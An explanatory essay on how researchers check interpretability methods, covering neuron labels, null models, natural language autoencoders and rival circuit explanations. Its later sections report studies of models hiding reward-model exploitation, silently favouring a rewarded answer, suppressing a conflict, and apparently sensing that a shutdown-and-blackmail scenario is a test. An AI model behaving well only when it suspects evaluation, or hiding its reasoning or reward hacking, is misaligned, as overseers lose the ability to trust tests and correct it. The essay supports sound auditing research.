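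On average, the new pictures activated the neurons 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. This is a good test of precision, because the pictures are new and the label alone determines what they show. It doesn't measure recall, because the "curly dense coat" neuron could also respond to carpets, and no picture made from that label would reveal it. Ji and colleagues also set aside neurons whose responses look scattered, so a high average doesn't mean every neuron has a good label.

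Some of the best results so far come from Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. In one of three tests of the descriptions, a judge could use them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another, a model could use a neuron's description to write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token dataset.

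The third test measured how the descriptions relate to the network's output. Removing a neuron's activation makes the model worse at predicting text. Tigges and colleagues replaced the removed activations with ones that a simulator had guessed from the description, and this recovered 73% of the lost performance that any such replacement could recover. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it weights each error by its effect on the model's predictions, not by its size. But it applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

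The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a random passage seldom has anything to do with a neuron's description and the judge only has to notice the topic. Suppose the neuron is active in 1% of passages, and the judge is 95% accurate both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't. Then only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out in ordinary text would activate the neuron. A harder test would use passages that are on the right topic but leave the neuron inactive.

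### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In the earlier example, a label had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, which is 0.25 better than guessing. Suppose researchers run the same pipeline on the same network with random connection strengths, so that it has learned nothing, and its labels reach 0.70. Labels can then beat guessing by 0.20 without any learning, so only the remaining 0.05, a fifth of the original label's advantage, can be credited to training. Researchers would have to compare averages over many labels to be sure of even that fifth, because 100 texts leave a margin of error of about 0.08 on a single label.

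Heap and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia, a family of language models that researchers often study because its training is public. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion connection strengths and trained autoencoders on several versions of each. One version was fully trained. Another had every trained strength replaced by a random number, with the same average and spread overall. A third kept only the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the network. A fourth was the model before training. Llama 3.1 then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the labels by fuzzing.

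The score was how often the judge would rank a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. For a judge that only answers yes or no, this equals balanced accuracy. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random networks about as well as those of the trained one, so this other common measure of quality did not distinguish them either.

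A further version of the experiment shows that the scoring worked. Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so that "money" never entered the network as the same numbers twice. Scores fell almost to chance. This suggests why the random networks did well. They scramble the numbers for "money" the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a "money" feature in the result. The label "the word *money*" is then true of the feature, even though the network has learned nothing about money. Heap and colleagues say that random networks may also add some of this structure themselves, but they leave the question open.

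They did find a difference in how many words each feature responded to, which label scores alone would not have shown. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to only one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't show the same rise.

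The overlap isn't universal. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier work on a one-layer model found that label scores separated trained from random networks. Another group found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess than in random ones. Researchers therefore can't use a random network's score from another study and have to run the comparison on their own model, texts and pipeline.

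### Dead salmon and null models

Neuroscientists had a similar shock in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The team had not corrected for the number of places tested, and among thousands of tests, some will look significant by chance.

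*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. In its simplest example, the language model BERT, with random weights, processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations. No such correction removes results that are far above chance but no better than a random network would give, as with the labels for the largest Pythia model, because the pattern is real and the mistake is in claiming that the network learned it.

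The remedy is for researchers to run the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack what they are looking for. Brain scientists have few good null models, but a neural network is easy to copy and alter, and researchers can alter it in different ways to answer different questions.

| Null model | What it keeps | If labels score as well on it |
|---|---|---|
| All connection strengths random | The texts and the network's layout | They need no learning |
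| Random apart from the embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | They need no learning beyond single tokens |
| One part of the network reset | Training everywhere else | They don't depend on what that part learned |
| Activations rotated at random | All the information, spread differently over the neurons | Individual neurons aren't special |
| A copy saved early in training | Whatever the network learned first | They describe something older than any ability it gained later |
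| Noise in place of each token's embedding | The trained connections | The scoring is probably faulty |

One random network is enough to reveal a large problem, but a proper test needs several because random networks vary. Suppose researchers build 19 random copies and run the full pipeline on each. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its average score would beat all 19 only one time in 20, which is the usual 5% threshold. The dead salmon paper formalises this kind of test for probes. The test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

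A null is good at catching claims that go beyond what the measurement supports, such as calling a feature a learned concept when it responds to a single word. It can't distinguish between two labels that fit equally well, such as "deception" and "denial" in the earlier example, because both could score far better on the trained network than on any random copy. It also can't show that the network uses a feature, because showing that requires an intervention.

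Researchers can also read too much into a failure to beat the null. The label "the word *money*" remains correct even if a random network gets the same score, and tracking that word may be very useful in the trained network. The equal scores mean only that researchers can't infer from the score that the network learned to track the word.

### Single neurons after all

Several studies in 2026 suggest that single neurons are better units to label than most researchers had thought. For years, most had trained sparse autoencoders to find features to label instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons form as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features do. This removes one reason for preferring features, though researchers may still be unable to understand even a short list of neurons.

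Neurons in Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata's October essay counts each direction, or "pole", separately. From preliminary audits of the model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, which leaves 2% to 4% not yet understood.

The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The two figures come from different models and different tests. The 1.7% figure came from an automatic score, while the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata's newer estimate for GPT-2 XL itself, about 70%, removes the difference between models but not between tests.

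Cammarata acknowledges that his percentage depends on where he sets thresholds, and that weak activations bring in more side meanings. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. His main explanation for the side meanings is that neurons pick up related meanings during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is believable when someone has tracked the neuron during training, but it is risky without such a record, because a determined reader can find a chain between almost any two things.

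One of his other examples is more persuasive. A neuron in a large model responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of scrambled characters from web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the scrambled strings, they turned out to be "pr" words too. The hypothesis that the neuron had a single function had correctly predicted something about the strings that nobody could see by looking at them.

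In the follow-up, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations made their model only 2.9% worse at predicting text. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, which labels describe best. But 2.9% is an average, and the loss could be much larger in some rare situation. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons do have several unrelated jobs.

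*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a version of Llama is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output (the program is called John the Ripper). The neuron's machine-written label doesn't mention John, because the pipeline that produced it used only the texts on which the neuron was active.

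Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts in different cases without ever contributing both at once. Whether "John" is one concept or two is also debatable, since the Gospel author and the program share only a name. Their study independently supports the general view that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought, but it can't confirm the 90% figure.

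To confirm that figure, people outside Goodfire would need to define "one main job" in advance and apply the definition to randomly chosen neurons, including their weak activations. At least two of them should judge each neuron separately. Their raw agreement would be weak evidence of reliability, because two people who each answered "one job" at random for 90% of neurons would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). They would also need null comparisons. Tigges and colleagues include baselines made from random directions in the network, which help show whether neurons differ from arbitrary directions. Running the same agents on an untrained copy of the network would show how many tidy descriptions they produce when the network has learned nothing.

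The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that how understandable neurons look depends on the data, and recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen. A label that works on ordinary web text may fail in those situations. Hindustan Times reports a related worry of Neel Nanda's, that even if each neuron makes sense by itself, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with one for socks.

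Researchers can partly avoid the argument over meanings by testing whether labels are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen partly by their labels detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. The right answer in the auditing test is known in advance, so a misleading label wastes the auditor's time and a good one leads to a finding that others can check.

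## Checking free-text readings of a model's internal state

A label describes what one neuron or feature responds to across many texts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that describes a whole activation, at one point in one text, in several sentences of plain English. These readings are much easier to use than a list of labels, but they are harder to check because each one contains many claims and the method gives the whole reading a single score.

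### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair to minimise the average squared error:

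L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Here h is the original activation, z is the explanation and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to small reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor gets better at rebuilding activations from those explanations.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

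FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If the average activation in the small network described earlier is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), guessing that average for the activation (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) gives a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. If the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), its error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, so the FVE for this one activation is 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.8. Over many activations, Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

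The loss does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, the FVE of some runs rose while their text became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking at various points in a text, and first trained both models on its answers. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. These steps keep the English fluent, but the verbalizer starts by imitating Claude's guesses about another model's thoughts.

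### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a reading can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation, without correctly describing what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer's reading of "I never took the money" is "a denial about money, which the model takes for a lie". The words "a denial about money" may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the rest can be false without lowering the score. False wording can even raise the score if it moves the rebuilt activation toward the original.

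*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a test by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who started one natural language autoencoder (NLA) from ordinary summaries and another from implausible ones. The two had nearly equal fractions of variance explained (FVE), at 0.70 and 0.68. But a judge model found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with only 0.7% of the second's.

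Denamganaï's own experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another model rewrote each explanation to make one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations. The original explanation's activation was closer to the real one in 60.2% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. When the original was compared with explanations of other conversations, its activation was closer in all 320 comparisons.

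The table shows how much different changes to an explanation increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, on average.

| Change to the explanation | Same meaning? | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| One claim made false in nearly the same words | No | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase | Yes | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different conversation | No | 23.86° |

A harmless paraphrase hurt the score about 30 times as much as a false claim did, partly for geometric reasons. The rebuilt activation was already 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one word moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error, so the new error was roughly √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, which hardly changes the score.

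In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims in explanations of ordinary web text, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements measurably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the explanation's gist, since it held up under paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words.

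The two models could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto found such a code in all five standard runs of a small artificial setting, and exposed it by substituting a separately trained reconstructor. The released NLAs seem to rely less on such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. In Denamganaï's tests, a typical rewrite by an outside model moved the rebuilt activation only 2% of the way towards that of another conversation.

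### How often the readings are false

One reading of a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. This is a confabulation, a specific and plausible statement that the evidence doesn't support. Confabulations about the model's internal state are much harder to catch than those about the input, which anyone can catch by rereading the input.

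Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied claims about the text a model is reading, which people can check against the text itself. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on passages such as one about Korean history, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim with the passage. Broad claims, such as that the text concerned records of the Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, though most false claims were related to the topic. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These are noisy averages, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

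*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. In one example, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reading gets the theme right but offers three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The explanations were still useful, since another model could use them to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

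A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. For example, the activation may encode a prediction of the next word even though that word hasn't appeared in the text. The high rate of unsupported claims also complicates Denamganaï's experiment, which depended on treating the original explanation as true. If many of the original's claims were already unsupported, some edits replaced one unsupported claim with another, and there was no reason for the original to score better. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

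Lek and colleagues also retrained three NLAs and found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed flat. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and an index of unsupported claims and writing defects. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they appear, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

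They trace part of the problem to squared error, which can fail to reward an informative reading. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A reading that correctly narrows this to east or west is informative, but it doesn't reduce the error. If μ is the average of the activations that remain possible, the smallest expected squared error for a reconstruction of length 1 is 2 − 2‖μ‖. The average is zero both for all four directions and for east and west alone, so the error is 2 with or without the reading.

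Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which makes such a clue useful. With Flow-NLA, 61% of claims were unsupported for Google's Gemma, compared with 78% under ordinary training. For each of the other two models, about 72% were unsupported, compared with more than 80% under ordinary training.

### Checking a reading by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read explanations for their themes and to test any resulting hypothesis in another way. The easiest test is to check whether a claim recurs across tokens. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. But the ten readings are not independent, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbalizer produces every reading. Checking for repetition therefore catches random fabrications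 much better than it catches errors the verbalizer makes consistently.

Other interpretability methods can test a particular reading. In one case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readings suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that answer. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, and found that an "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature.

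The readings also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of the arithmetic but doesn't test this interpretation.

The most persuasive check was against the model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the readings mentioned that language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model took the user for a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers had not, and they later found such data. Showing that the data caused the behaviour would require training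 a model without it, but if the nationality in the readings had been invented, they would have been unlikely to lead anyone to the data.

Researchers can also edit a reading and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the reading at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version, took the difference Δ, and added it to the real activation at a strength α:

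h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the rebuilt one changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, but not in Opus 4.6.

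Adding "mouse" to an activation might make that word more likely whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the reading and added the resulting difference, odd answers increased more than with a random change.

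Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but note that the added difference may work like a new instruction in the prompt. In that case the experiment doesn't show that the reading described a belief. The behaviour also depends on small details, and it doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface, the only access most outsiders have.

A successful edit supports only the part of the reading that the researchers changed. The reading that correctly mentioned the rabbit also mentioned the white jacket.

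### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The hardest reading to check is that the model believes it is being tested, because the model may not mention this belief and nobody has a record of what it believed. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, good results reveal little about how it will behave elsewhere.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, it chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. A reading of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

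To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readings at 50 random tokens in each response and had a model grade them. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any reading did. The grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 readings. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of ordinary use of its chatbot. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never voiced suspicion on seven of those.

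The 5% threshold is low. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own programming work, and with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 13%. Counting a transcript as aware if any one of its 50 readings is flagged also magnifies rare mistakes. If each reading independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The rates of 16% and 26% are therefore much stronger evidence than rates just above 5%.

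Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to change the model's suspicion directly. They computed the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this difference increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some differences were within the noise.

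Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to all of this in the same way. In one control, measured awareness was also low on real requests that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts. This partly answers the objection, because such requests look somewhat like safety tests. But both of the flagged programming transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so a reading can reflect a conversation's topic rather than a belief that the conversation is a test. The method also missed some awareness in the blackmail test, where it detected less than the model openly expressed, and even readings right next to those statements showed none.

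It would help to keep a prompt's format fixed and change only the evidence that it is a test. The readings might still change with that evidence even if the model concluded nothing from it. A null model would have to be a copy of Opus known never to suspect a test, and it is unclear how anyone could make one.

This uncertainty hardly matters to a developer who wants to know which of two tests looks more artificial. The developer can compare the two tests' rates, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. But a developer who wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test needs to know that the activation represents a belief and that this belief affected the model's behavior.

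### Whose knowledge a reading contains

A verbalizer may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier verbalizers on facts such as a country's currency. The best of them answered 64% of questions correctly from the activations of Meta's Llama 3, but Llama 3 did equally well when given only the original text. For another model, Ministral, accuracy was 68% from the text alone and 61% from the activations.

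Li and colleagues could also answer many of the questions using input text they recovered from the activations. When they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, it tended to make up answers from that knowledge. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it is even harder to tell which model's knowledge a reading contains.

Activation oracles are verbalizers that answer a researcher's question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" They are convenient, but the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that simple rewordings of the question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so a reference to Russian in its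 reading is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

NLAs may sometimes convey more than a model can report from the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. It did better from readings of its own activations than from the text for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, wrote the summaries on which the verbalizer first trained, so part of the skill may have come from them. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools, including NLAs, were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

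*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to find where an error arose. Its method rebuilds the input text from an activation, and then a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. Anyone can compare that text with the original to see whether the rebuilding step lost a detail. The method beat the best earlier verbalizer by up to 17 percentage points on questions about gist and 9 on questions about details. But it is designed only to reproduce the input, so it isn't suited to revealing a plan that the input doesn't contain.

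### Training NLAs for audits

Auditors can tolerate many false leads if some are true and they can confirm which ones. In an auditing game, researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found this underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors without an NLA.

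Longer training can make NLAs better at some auditing tasks and worse at others. Bazzani and Mossing trained 12 NLAs for 500 rounds each, and performance on every evaluation improved during the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the readings got worse at revealing how Qwen solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. The readings got better at revealing a secret word that Qwen had learned to withhold. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may crowd out information that auditors want but that does little for reconstruction.

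They also had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. Fifty extra rounds of this at the end of training made the readings substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. When they did it throughout training, the readings became vague. For example, one text was an announcement for a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary reading wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one mentioned only an academic event in a "likely university setting". Opus could check claims about the text and its likely continuation, but claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised. This training therefore can't directly correct the confabulations that matter most in an audit.

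Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. During its training, extra components learn to predict chosen content from its activations, which pushes the model to keep that content easy to read. A separate probe trained later can check what a verbalizer writes. On the small model Pythia-160M, such a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training.

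The probe still reached 95% when an adversary chose the false words that best preserved the reconstruction score, while the one without the extra training fell to 51%, about chance. But developers must choose the content in advance, and the probe shows only that the model stores it. In Dingeto's tests, changing the activation that held this content barely affected what the model did.

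## Testing whether a different explanation fits equally well

A probe can show that a network stores some content, but several incompatible explanations of what the network does with that content may fit the same evidence. An explanation is identifiable if it fits the evidence and no incompatible explanation fits equally well. Two explanations are incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

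### Too little evidence, or too many mechanisms

A network that computes XOR receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check separately for "only the left one" and "only the right one", and output 1 if either check succeeds. Both methods give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs, so nobody can tell from the outputs which one the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem underspecification. Looking inside the network may solve it, because only the first method needs a part that detects when both inputs are 1.

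The network might also contain both methods, each able to produce the right output alone, which is called overdetermination. A researcher who keeps only the parts for one method will find that the network still works, and may conclude that it uses that method. A colleague who keeps only the parts for the other method will have equally good evidence for a different conclusion. If they instead remove one method at a time from the full network, the output never changes, so neither method seems to matter.

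Researchers can reduce underspecification by limiting the kinds of explanation they will accept, for example to simple ones. To address overdetermination, they need more targeted interventions. In this example, removing both methods at once would break the network and show that each had been compensating for the other's removal. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't help with either of these problems.

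### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small enough to test every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

They then looked for the logical operations that each circuit's neurons could be performing. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0; 0.4 or 0.5 when only one input is 1; and 1.0 when both are 1. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.2 as "on", the neuron detects that at least one input is 1, but if the cut-off is 0.75, it detects that both are. Either interpretation is acceptable as long as the interpretations of later neurons are consistent with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 536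 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, and most were incompatible with one another.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might carry it out. They then intervened on the activations there to check that the output changed as the algorithm implies. They tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two. The interventions did not single out one explanation, even though intervention is usually better evidence than observation.

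Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not settle which was correct, and it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different interpretation because it uses one more neuron. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because it left the network with less spare capacity.

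These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four inputs on which rival explanations could differ. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts that a rival explanation could use. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. These are parts of circuits for the whole network only if the earlier layers also contain a working circuit. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. That is reasonable, but their experiments can't show how common the problem is in such models.

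### Two accounts of a network that combines shuffles

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns networks that learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Researchers can test all 14,400 pairs, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. It is possible to give each shuffle a a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles produces the matrix for their combined effect. On this account, the network does that multiplication and then gives each possible answer c the score

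tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, ρ(c)⁻¹ exactly undoes the other two matrices, and the sum is as large as it can be. The same method can add hours on a clock, with a rotation for each matrix. If the clock shows 9 and 5 hours pass, the score for answer c is 2 cos(30° × (14 − c)). This is 2 for 2 o'clock but only 1.73 for 3 o'clock.

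Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for their account. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. When they removed the part of the neurons' activations that encoded the main family's product, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing the parts their account treated as irrelevant did not hurt its performance.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same network design but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that nearly every neuron assigns the same number to all the shuffles in certain sets, which mathematicians call cosets. One neuron, for example, helps check whether the card that starts in position 5 ends in position 1. It assigns the first shuffle −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if that shuffle moves the card to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. It assigns the second shuffle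 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if that shuffle fills position 1 with the card from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the positions match, which means the card ends in position 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify the combined shuffle without multiplying any matrices.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their own account equally well, and they could not find the multiplication in the neurons. They also tested their account with interventions on 128 networks, and the results matched their predictions.

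In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then repeated those interventions on networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. These networks can't use cosets in this way, because 53 is prime and the hours can't be divided into suitable sets. They therefore served as a null model. The table gives the average accuracy after each change.

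| Change to the network | Card shuffles | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers used for the two inputs | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons pass on the size of negative sums instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the error measure used in training for both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had considered that effect very strange and counted it as evidence for the coset account. But the clock networks responded the same way to every change, so the interventions could have ruled out a wrong account but gave little support to the coset account in particular.

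### What settled the dispute

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier teams missed. In the card networks, the matrices move a small set of points onto one another, just as a shuffle moves cards. The most common family of matrices moves five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A neuron that tracks one of these points has the matrix pattern Chughtai and colleagues described. It also assigns the same number to every shuffle that sends the point to the same place, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues described. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron has both patterns exactly when it tracks one of these points. The earlier teams made correct observations about single neurons, but neither had fully worked out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

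This account also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled them. The common family needs a set of only five points, so a complete circuit for it takes at least 5² = 25 neurons. The rare one needs ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons.

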